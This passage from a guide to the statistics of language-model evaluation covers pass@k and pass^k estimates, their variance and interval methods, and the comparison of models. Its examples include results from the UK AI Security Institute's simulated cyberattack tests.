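| How likely is a single attempt to work? | pass@1 |
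| Which model is more accurate per attempt? | Difference in pass@1, with an interval |
| Can someone with k tries, who can recognise a success, get at least one? | pass@k |
| Will the system work k times in a row? | pass^k |
| How much does a success cost on average? | Cost per attempt divided by p |

The choice of k should also depend on the situation. Pass@100 is relevant to an attacker who can make 100 attempts, but is of little use to a customer who will try twice. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting single-attempt success, pass@k and pass^k together, each with its uncertainty. All three can be computed from the same per-task counts, so reporting them requires no extra runs.

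## How uncertain is the result on a single task?

How often a model succeeds on a task can vary by chance, and so can its estimated pass@k. Evaluators can describe this uncertainty with a standard error or an interval. The standard error has an exact formula, but the usual way of applying it fails when a model never succeeds, as is common on dangerous tasks.

### Variance from overlapping sets

The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact variance for the set-counting estimate of pass@k on one task:

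variance = Σ w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

The sum runs from r = 1 to r = k, and w(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k attempts share exactly r attempts.

The formula follows because the estimate is an average of one score per set. The variance of an average is the average covariance over all pairs of scores, where covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together. Two sets with no attempts in common have independent scores, so their covariance is zero. Two sets that share r attempts contain 2k − r different attempts, and both sets fail only if all of those attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(2k − r). The covariance of their scores is this probability minus (1 − p)^(2k), the probability that both sets would fail if their scores were independent.

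For 20 attempts, k = 5 and p = 0.1, the calculation is:

| Attempts in common | Share of pairs | Covariance | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 44% | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.082 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.5% | 0.18 or more | 0.001 |
| Total | | | 0.051 |

The square root of 0.051 is 0.23, the standard error given earlier for this case. The 15,504 sets carry much less information than 15,504 separate tests would, because four-fifths of the pairs of sets overlap.

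More attempts reduce the overlap. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which applies the same argument to a different estimate, gives the average number of shared attempts as k²/n. For k = 5, increasing the number of attempts from 20 to 200 lowers this average from 1.25 to 0.125 and the standard error from 0.23 to about 0.07.

When n is much larger than k, a simpler formula is nearly exact. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies the pass@k estimate as a U-statistic, which is the general name for an average over all subsets of a sample, and applies a theorem that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. For pass@k, the theorem gives:

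variance ≈ k² × p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n

This gives a standard error of 0.22 in the example, close to the exact 0.23. At k = 10 with the same 20 attempts, it gives 0.26, while the exact value is 0.29, so evaluators with few attempts should use the exact formula.

The approximation also shows that the uncertainty is greatest when p is about 1/(2k). For pass@10, that is about one success in 20 attempts, the kind of rare success that safety evaluators look for.

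Fang and colleagues calculated the largest standard error that any p could produce and concluded that making n two to four times k gives stable results. Their evidence is for whole benchmarks, where 32 attempts per problem and k = 16 gave a worst-case margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for an average over 500 problems. Averaging over 500 problems divides the margin by √500, or about 22, so the worst-case margin on one problem is about 65 points. With 128 attempts and k = 32, it is still about 43 points. Their advice is reasonable for an average over many tasks, but not for deciding whether a model can do one dangerous task.

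### When the standard error is zero

The exact formula needs the true p, so evaluators usually substitute the observed rate, c/n. The estimated standard error is then zero if every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded, as with the simple interval for p. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a standard error of zero doesn't mean the true probability is exactly 0 or 1.

The mistake is easy to make with a small n. If p is 0.1, about 35% of studies with ten attempts will have no successes. Each of those studies will estimate pass@10 as 0, with a standard error of 0, although the true value is 0.65.

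Other common methods have the same problem. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, but if all the results are failures, every new sample contains only failures. Student's t, a standard correction for small samples, widens the interval by multiplying the standard error by a larger number, which has no effect when the standard error is zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, notes that both methods then give an interval from 0 to 0, which contains the true value only if it is exactly zero.

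Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, measured the coverage of such intervals, meaning how often they contain the true success probability p. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the "plus or minus two standard errors" rule for large samples. They drew values of p evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 yes-or-no results. On small samples, the coverage of both the usual interval and the bootstrap fell well short of the stated level. This was unavoidable with three results, because half of such tests end in all failures or all successes, and both methods then give an interval of zero width that misses p.

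The usual 95% interval is still unreliable when a task has only one success. With 1 success in 20 attempts, the estimated pass@5 is 0.25 and its estimated standard error is 0.20, so the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.64. The lower end is impossible because pass@5 can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. An exact method gives an interval of about 0.01 to 0.76.

### Three intervals for p

Better intervals for pass@k start with an interval for p. Three common choices are the Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals.

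The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every value of p that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. For example, if 3 of 10 attempts succeed, the upper limit is 0.652, the value of p at which 3 or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is 0.067, the value at which 3 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%.

Software usually finds them with beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that statisticians use to describe unknown probabilities:

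lower limit = 2.5% point of Beta(c, n − c + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% point of Beta(c + 1, n − c)

With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with n successes the upper limit is 1.

The Wilson interval keeps the idea of two standard errors but calculates the standard error differently. For each possible p, it asks whether the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of that p, using the standard error that p itself would produce. The interval therefore keeps its width when the observed rate is zero. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

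[c + z²/2 ± z × √(c(n − c)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The Jeffreys interval is the credible interval from the Jeffreys prior. Its limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of Beta(c + ½, n − c + ½). The parameters of this distribution are midway between those of the two beta distributions that Clopper–Pearson uses, so the Jeffreys interval always fits inside the Clopper–Pearson one. By convention, its lower limit is 0 when there are no successes.

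For ten attempts, the 95% intervals for p are:

| Successes | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.31 | 0 to 0.28 | 0 to 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.003 to 0.45 | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.01 to 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.60 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.30 to 0.85 |

Statisticians disagree about which interval to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval because the Clopper–Pearson interval is usually wider than necessary. Their simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, since it drew the true probabilities from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the probabilities from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small samples but improved quickly with more data.

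*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), a paper on safeguards for systems that sometimes misread their surroundings, uses Clopper–Pearson intervals because its safety proof requires coverage that never drops below the stated level. The coverage of Wilson intervals can drop below that level, especially when p is near 0 or 1. For instance, if p is 0.017 and there are ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval contains p only 84% of the time. A single success puts the lower limit at 0.018, so the interval misses p whenever the model succeeds at least once.

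For dangerous capabilities, an upper limit that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high. After ten failures, the Jeffreys interval ends at 0.22, but a task with a p of 0.22 would still produce ten straight failures about 8% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit falls below the true p at most 2.5% of the time, so it is safer for arguing that a model probably can't do something. The narrower intervals are fine for describing performance in general.

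### From p to pass@k

Pass@k always rises with p, so evaluators can convert an interval for p by putting each limit into the formula:

lower limit for pass@k = 1 − (1 − lower limit for p)^k

upper limit for pass@k = 1 − (1 − upper limit for p)^k

The converted interval has the same coverage as the interval for p, because it contains the true pass@k exactly when the interval for p contains the true p.

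The exact range given earlier for 2 successes in 20 attempts, about 1% to 32%, is the Clopper–Pearson interval for p. It converts to limits of 0.06 and 0.85 for pass@5, so 20 attempts leave that score very uncertain.

This conversion also works when k is larger than n, although no unbiased estimate exists in that case. It assumes independent attempts with a fixed p, and it applies to one task at a time. Converting an interval for a benchmark's average success rate would repeat the pooling error.

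### What a run of failures rules out

When a model fails all n attempts, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit has a short formula. *Scoring What Matters* gives the two-sided 95% version, 1 − 0.025^(1/n). An evaluator who only wants to know how capable the model could be can put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, which gives a one-sided limit:

upper limit for p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

upper limit for pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

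If n and k are both 10 and all ten attempts fail, the upper limit for pass@10 is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. The failures are therefore compatible with a model that would succeed at least once in ten attempts 95% of the time.

Ten attempts at a task are only one test of whether the model can succeed within ten attempts. A model with a pass@10 of 0.95 fails all ten attempts 5% of the time, so ten failures can't rule out a pass@10 of 0.95 at 95% confidence.

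The limit falls slowly as the failures accumulate:

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit for p | Upper limit for pass@10 | Upper limit for pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 285 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

For a large n, the upper limit for p is about 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians know as the rule of three. To bring the limit for pass@k down to some target t, the evaluator needs at least this many failures and no successes:

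n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − t)

For pass@10 and a target of 0.10, the model has to fail 285 attempts in a row (284.3, rounded up). That is about 28 sets of ten, because 0.9^28.4 is 0.05. For pass@100, the same target takes 2,844 attempts.

A Jeffreys limit is lower. After ten failures, the limit on pass@10 is 0.85, and it falls to 0.10 after about 180 failures instead of 285. It is lower because its prior makes very low values of p fairly likely before any testing.

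The lower limit stays at zero until an attempt succeeds, however many fail first. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harmful outputs are rare, it can take an extremely large sample to get a lower limit above zero. The first success raises the limit only slightly. One success in ten attempts gives a two-sided lower limit of 0.0025 for p and 0.025 for pass@10.

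The same reasoning applies in reverse when a model succeeds in all ten of ten attempts. The estimated pass^10 is 1, but the true probability of ten straight successes could be as low as 0.05 at one-sided 95% confidence.

### Testing a long task in steps

Evaluators can sometimes learn more from failures by dividing a long task into steps and starting the model from a prepared state for each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows what follows if every such attempt fails, using an example in which the model fails ten attempts at each of four steps.

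Forty failed attempts at the whole task would put p below 0.088 at 97.5% confidence. Forty failures spread over the four steps give a much lower upper bound, because the model has to pass every step. The highest pass probability still consistent with these failures occurs when each step has a success probability of 0.088. The chance of passing all four in a row is then 0.088^4, or about 0.00006.

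How well this protects against repeated attempts depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. If the attacker must start over after each failure, the probability of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the attacker keeps all completed steps, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts. An attacker who still has a stolen password after failing at the next step is closer to the second case.

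Both figures depend on the assumption that, whatever happened earlier in a real attack, the model never does better on a step than it did from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check this. The assumption could fail if the model learns something useful in step one and applies it in step three.

### Three out of ten, then six out of ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether models can carry out a complete cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget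 of 100 million tokens per attempt.

The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10. The table shows the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals:

| Result | Interval for p | Interval for pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
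| Newer checkpoint, 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

A single completed attack is enough to show that the model can complete it in this setup. Three completions also suggest that success isn't very rare, because if p were only 0.01, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts would be about one in 9,000. Even at the lower limit of 0.07, someone with ten attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. But the success rate is still very uncertain. The test network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

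It is less clear that the newer checkpoint is better at this task. The two checkpoints had three and six successes in ten attempts each. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of results, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both checkpoints have the same p and chance alone divides the nine successes between them. That probability is about 37%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

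That 37% isn't the probability that the checkpoints are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues warn that Fisher's test is too conservative with small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian comparison. With a uniform prior for each checkpoint, the AISI counts give about a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher p. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure.

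AISI has some further evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21, so this result is suggestive but also inconclusive on its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint. The two may not be equally capable, since their true success probabilities could differ by about 35 percentage points in either direction.

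The success rates of the models that failed are just as uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had ten attempts at The Last Ones with the same budget and never completed it, so its p could be as high as 0.26 at one-sided 95% confidence. GPT-5.3-Codex had only five attempts at the full budget, so its p could be as high as 0.45, well above the rate AISI observed for the earlier Mythos checkpoint. Showing that Opus 4.6 has a pass@10 below 0.10 would take 285 failed attempts and up to 28.5 billion tokens.

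AISI also reports how many steps each model completed, which gives more information when there are few attempts. The earlier Mythos checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. An attempt that fails at step 30 gets the same yes-or-no score as one that fails at step 2. With only yes-or-no scores, evaluators need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per model for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

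## How uncertain is an average over many tasks?

An average over many tasks is usually more precise than the estimate for any one of them, because random errors partly cancel. But the choice of tasks adds random error too, and whether the standard error should include it depends on what the evaluator wants the average to describe.

### The same score with three standard errors

Qwen3.8-27B had an average success rate of about 52% on Thinkingbox, whose 507 tasks come from five business areas. The standard errors that Milletarì and Kundu give for each area imply very different amounts of uncertainty about that 52%:

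| What the score should describe | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These 507 tasks | 0.4 points |
| Similar tasks in the same five areas | 1.5 points |
| Business areas in general | 3.3 points |

The last figure is rough because it rests on only five area scores, which ranged from 46% to 64%.

A standard error for a wider class of tasks treats the benchmark's tasks as independent random draws from that class. Milletarì and Kundu call this a modelling assumption and warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Experts who build a set of hacking challenges usually pick them for variety or difficulty, so it may not be clear what class they represent. A standard error for the benchmark's tasks alone doesn't need this assumption, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty about how a model would do on a new task.

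### The two parts of the variance

Suppose a benchmark has M tasks with n attempts at each. The observed success rate on one task is the sum of three things:

observed rate = average for the wider class + this task's difference from that average + luck in the attempts

The average for the wider class is a fixed number, so it adds no variance. The task's difference from that average varies with the choice of task, and its variance is the between-task variance. Luck in the attempts has variance p(1 − p)/n on a task with success probability p. Luck averages zero on every task, whether easy or hard, so it is uncorrelated with the task's difficulty and the two variances add. Averaging over M independently chosen tasks then divides the sum by M:

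variance of the average = [between-task variance + (average of p(1 − p))/n] / M

More attempts shrink only the within-task part, while more tasks shrink both. For the score on these exact tasks, the between-task variance drops out.

The same formula works for pass@k. The between-task variance is now the variance of the tasks' true pass@k values, and the within-task variance is the average variance of the set-counting estimate on a single task. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then with 20 tasks and 20 attempts per task, the average pass@5 has a standard error of 0.061 as an estimate for the wider class of tasks and 0.025 as an estimate for those 20 tasks alone. With five attempts per task, the standard errors rise to 0.083 and 0.062.

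For the wider class, evaluators can calculate pass@k for each task, take the standard deviation of those M estimates and divide it by √M. They don't have to estimate the two parts of the uncertainty separately, because each task's estimate already includes the random error from its own attempts.

### Repeated attempts are not extra tasks

Milletarì and Kundu simulated what happens when an evaluator ignores which attempts belong to the same task. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks evenly from 0 to 1 and generated 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.073 for the wider class of tasks. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave the same average but a standard error of 0.025. A 95% interval based on the smaller error would run from about 0.43 to 0.53, instead of 0.34 to 0.63.

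Luck in the attempts contributed a standard error of only 0.020, so about 93% of the variance came from differences between tasks. Extending the simulation to 100 attempts per task further shrank the incorrect standard error but barely changed the correct one.

The formula shows how evaluators could spend 400 attempts on tasks like these:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for the wider class |
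|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

The incorrect figure of 0.025 would be correct for 400 different tasks with one attempt each. Evaluators can't estimate pass@k from one attempt per task when k is greater than 1, because the set-counting formula requires at least k attempts per task. New tasks can also cost far more than new attempts, especially when experts have to build a simulated network for each one.

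In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to evaluation statistics from Anthropic, Miller (2024) calculates how quickly the benefit of repeated attempts shrinks. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two attempts per task reduce the variance of the average by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In an example with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero turns a 60% chance of a correct answer into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. This removes the randomness within each task but triples the variance between tasks, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for one attempt per task at the original temperature, and more attempts no longer reduce it.

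### Tasks that come in groups

Dividing by M also assumes that the tasks are independent of one another. Benchmarks often contain several questions about one passage or several challenges built on one software flaw, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for these relationships:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/M²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

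Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks in the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If the model tends to pass or fail tasks in a group together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large.

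DAPLab counts six graded tasks per program in SRE-Bench, which raises the same issue. If a model always met either all six objectives for a program or none of them, an ordinary standard error over the graded tasks would be too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Results from repeated attempts at one task are also related, which is why Miller rejects pooling them.

### Benchmarks with few tasks

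Miller recommends the usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but Bowyer and colleagues argue that many current benchmarks are too small for it. Their simulations apply both to a benchmark with one attempt at each of N independently drawn tasks and to repeated attempts at one task.

With 100 tasks, they found that the usual 95% interval contained the true average in only 92.5% of tests. An exact calculation for the same set-up, in which the true average is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, gives the coverage for smaller benchmarks:

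| Tasks | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

Coverage is worst when the true average is close to 0 or 1, as it may be for a dangerous capability that is just emerging. If the true average is 2%, about 13% of tests with 100 tasks will contain no successes, and their intervals will have zero width.

Wilson and Bayesian intervals also work for a benchmark's pass@k if evaluators make exactly k attempts per task, because each task then has a single yes-or-no result. OpenAI's pass@4 scores on SRE-Bench meet this condition. Astra solved 260 of 262 tasks, for which the usual interval is 98.2% to 100.3%, which extends past the possible maximum of 100%. The Wilson interval is 97.3% to 99.8% for Astra and 62.9% to 74.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 180 tasks. These intervals treat the 262 tasks as independent draws from a wider class.

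With more than k attempts per task, each task's pass@k estimate can be a fraction rather than just 0 or 1, so a Wilson interval no longer fits. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many interval methods on simulated data and small samples from real benchmarks. For averages of fractional scores from 15 to 100 tasks, Arawjo recommends a Student's t interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0 and 1. This is probably the best available choice for an average of per-task pass@k estimates, but the tests used one score per task, and Arawjo leaves methods for repeated attempts to later work.

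The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks. Arawjo notes that in proposed guidelines, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty but make no recommendations for such small samples. Small benchmarks matter in safety work. ExploitBench, for example, has only 41 tasks.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

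When two models attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends subtracting their scores task by task and calculating the standard error from those differences. A task that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so much of the between-task variance cancels:

variance of the difference = variance for A + variance for B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance here is between the two models' average scores, and it is positive if they tend to find the same tasks hard.

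Suppose two models each make ten attempts at 100 tasks, with success probabilities again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each model's average has a standard error of 3.2 points. If an evaluator treats the two results as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points. If the evaluator instead pairs the results by subtracting them task by task, and the models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, the standard error is only 2.6 points. Pairing reduces only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, not the luck in each model's attempts, so it offers no advantage when the evaluator cares only about these 100 tasks. Evaluators can also pair pass@k estimates by subtracting them for each task.

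The standard error of a comparison also depends on whether it covers only the benchmark's tasks or a wider class. Milletarì and Kundu report that extra training raised Qwen's success rate on Thinkingbox's retail tasks by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 0.8. Chance variation between attempts would by itself produce a standard error of about that size, so the 0.8 figure seems to apply only to the benchmark's 98 retail tasks. If the true gain had a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the standard error for retail tasks in general would be about 1.7 points, and the gain would be 2.3 standard errors from zero instead of about five.

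When two models are compared on few tasks, with one yes-or-no result per model on each, the usual paired interval is too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that estimates the correlation between the models along with their success rates. In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett and Price's interval did better in the worst cases and was much faster to compute, while the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 tasks.

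The Bonett–Price interval uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. If a is the number that only model A solved, b the number that only model B solved, and N the number of tasks, the calculation is:

x = (a + 1)/(N + 2) and y = (b + 1)/(N + 2)

interval = x − y ± 1.96 × √{[x + y − (x − y)²] / (N + 2)}

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, A solves 12 that B doesn't, and B solves 4 that A doesn't. The usual paired interval for A's advantage is 0.3 to 15.7 points, so A appears to be better. The Bonett–Price interval is −0.2 to 15.9 points, which includes zero, so A may not be better.

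Comparing many models creates more chances to find a difference that isn't real. Arawjo gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. Even if all 40 were equally good, about 39 pairs would appear significantly different by chance at the usual 5% level. Evaluators therefore need wider intervals for many comparisons, and Arawjo recommends the Šidák method for setting the width.

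### Resampling tasks and attempts

For a benchmark's average pass@k, the bootstrap works like this:

1. Draw M tasks from the benchmark, putting each one back before the next draw. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, take n attempts from that task's own results, again putting each one back, and count the successes.
3. Apply the set-counting formula to each count and average the M values.
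4. Repeat this several thousand times, then take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

This procedure counts the luck in the attempts twice, because each task's original result already contains some luck and step 2 adds more. With many tasks, four attempts at each and evenly spread success probabilities, it makes the standard error for pass@1 about 12% too large. To describe the wider class of tasks, evaluators would do better to skip step 2 and keep each task's original count of successes. To describe only these tasks, they can skip step 1 and resample the attempts.

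Resampling attempts also lowers pass@k estimates when k is above 1. A task with 2 successes in 20 attempts has an estimated pass@5 of 0.447, but its resampled estimates average 0.410, the same as the plug-in estimate. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this shift. The shift is severe when n equals k. A task with one success in five attempts has a pass@5 estimate of 1, but about a third of its resamples contain no success. If n is much larger than k, evaluators can avoid most of the shift by taking only the standard error from the resamples and centring the interval on the original estimate.

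An interval that resamples only the attempts leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo quotes a label on recent Anthropic results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." Arawjo complains that the label doesn't make clear what Anthropic calculated, but read literally, it describes bars that reflect only chance variation between attempts. In Milletarì and Kundu's example with 20 tasks, such bars would be about a quarter as wide as bars for the wider class of tasks.

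Researchers disagree about how useful the bootstrap is. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple average over many questions but allows it for complicated estimates. Arawjo strongly advises against it for fewer than 100 tasks because most versions gave intervals that were too narrow. On paired yes-or-no results, no version reached the stated coverage, even with 100 tasks. Resampling can't make up for having few tasks, since it only reuses the same ones. With 20 tasks, resampling whole tasks gives a standard error about 2.5% smaller than the ordinary formula.

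### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model describes the differences between tasks explicitly. Bowyer and colleagues built one for tasks that come in groups, and it also fits repeated attempts if each task counts as a group. The model has two main unknowns: θ, the average success probability in the wider class, and d, which controls how similar the tasks are. It assumes that each task's success probability follows a beta distribution:

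p for each task ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

successes on each task ~ Binomial(n, p)

When d is large, p is close to θ for every task. When d is small, most tasks are very easy or very hard for the model.

To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw many pairs of θ and d from a prior and calculate the probability of the observed counts under each pair. They then resample the pairs in proportion to those probabilities. The middle 95% of the resampled θ values is a 95% credible interval for the average success rate. In their simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely on small samples.

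Each pair of θ and d also gives a value of pass@k for the wider class:

pass@k = 1 − [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)]

with a = dθ and b = d(1 − θ). If θ is 0.1 and d is very large, pass@5 is 0.41, because every task has a p of about 0.1. If d is 1, it is only 0.21, because a few easy tasks account for most of the successes. The interval for pass@k therefore has to include uncertainty about d, and calculating pass@k for every resampled pair does this.

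Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model for pass@k but don't test one, and they say they don't know how best to build a corresponding interval with the central limit theorem. The two-level variance provides such an interval when there are many tasks and at least k attempts at each. A hierarchical model is more useful when there are few tasks or few attempts at each, but its results then depend more on its assumptions. For example, a beta distribution with a single peak would poorly describe a benchmark in which half the tasks are impossible and the rest have a p of about 0.3.

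### Why bars of one standard error mislead

Many charts show error bars one standard error above and below the average. With enough tasks, such a range contains the true value about 68% of the time, but Arawjo argues in a post that readers assume it almost certainly does. A 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

Whether error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval matters most when readers check whether two bars overlap. If two independent averages have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the gap between the averages is about 1.4 times its own standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If their 95% bars just touch, the gap is larger, and equally good models would show one at least that large only about 0.6% of the time.

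In a post, Arawjo found that Google DeepMind reported averages plus or minus standard errors for a mathematics system, and that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. Scale AI, a company that runs model leaderboards, called its bars only a "range". The only report Arawjo found that used 95% intervals as error bars came from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

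A standard error is still useful in a table. Miller recommends printing it in brackets below each score, along with the number of tasks and groups. If the benchmark is large, readers can multiply the standard error by 1.96 to get the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. For a small benchmark, or a score close to 0% or 100%, the proper interval isn't symmetrical, so readers need the interval itself.

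Even 95% bars, drawn separately for each model, can't show the result of a paired comparison. In the example of two models tested on the same 100 tasks, each bar extends about 6 points either way. If the models' averages differ by 6 points, the bars overlap heavily, but the paired interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 11 points and excludes zero.

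## Can a few attempts predict success over many more?

With 16 attempts at each task, evaluators can estimate pass@k directly only up to k = 16. They often need it for a much larger k, because a determined attacker could make a thousand attempts and a popular model's users together make far more. But a thousand attempts can cost too much. A thousand attempts on AISI's simulated company network, at 100 million tokens each, would take 100 billion tokens per model.

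Evaluators sometimes extrapolate from the attempts they have. But 16 failures in a row are consistent with both an impossible task and one with a 0.01 chance of success per attempt, which a model would almost certainly solve at least once in a thousand attempts. Every extrapolation therefore depends on an assumption about how common each kind of task is.

### Fitting a curve

Researchers can check an extrapolation only if someone has actually made the larger number of attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) supplied much of the data for such checks in *Large Language Monkeys*. They ran open models 10,000 times per problem on samples of 128 to 140 problems from several benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems) and CodeContests (competitive programming). On SWE-bench Lite, where the model must fix bugs in real software, they stopped at 250 attempts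 to limit the cost.

Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved only 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt but 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. If it had had a 0.27% chance of solving each MATH problem on every attempt, it would have solved all of them within 10,000 attempts, so the problems must have differed widely in difficulty.

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes many of these curves:

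pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here a and b are negative numbers chosen to fit the data. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 of 60%. The curve through those two points has a = −1.20 and b = −0.31, and it gives a pass@1000 of 87%.

The formula fitted some results poorly, most obviously those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, on a benchmark of formal proofs. Its predicted success rate always approaches 100% as k grows, so it can't be right for a benchmark that contains impossible tasks. Fitting a curve to the results of 10,000 attempts is also easier than predicting those results from 16, so a good fit doesn't show that the formula could have predicted them well.

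### How very hard tasks slow the curve down

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with each additional attempt. The average failure rate over a benchmark, 1 − pass@k, usually shrinks much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slower decline to a few very hard tasks.

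Suppose a benchmark's tasks have success probabilities, p, spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 100 attempts at each task, the model has almost certainly solved every task with a p well above 0.01, so most unsolved tasks have a p of about 0.01 or less. After 200 attempts, most have a p of about 0.005 or less, and the benchmark has half as many tasks in that range. Doubling the number of attempts therefore roughly halves the average failure rate, which in this example is exactly 1/(k + 1) after k attempts.

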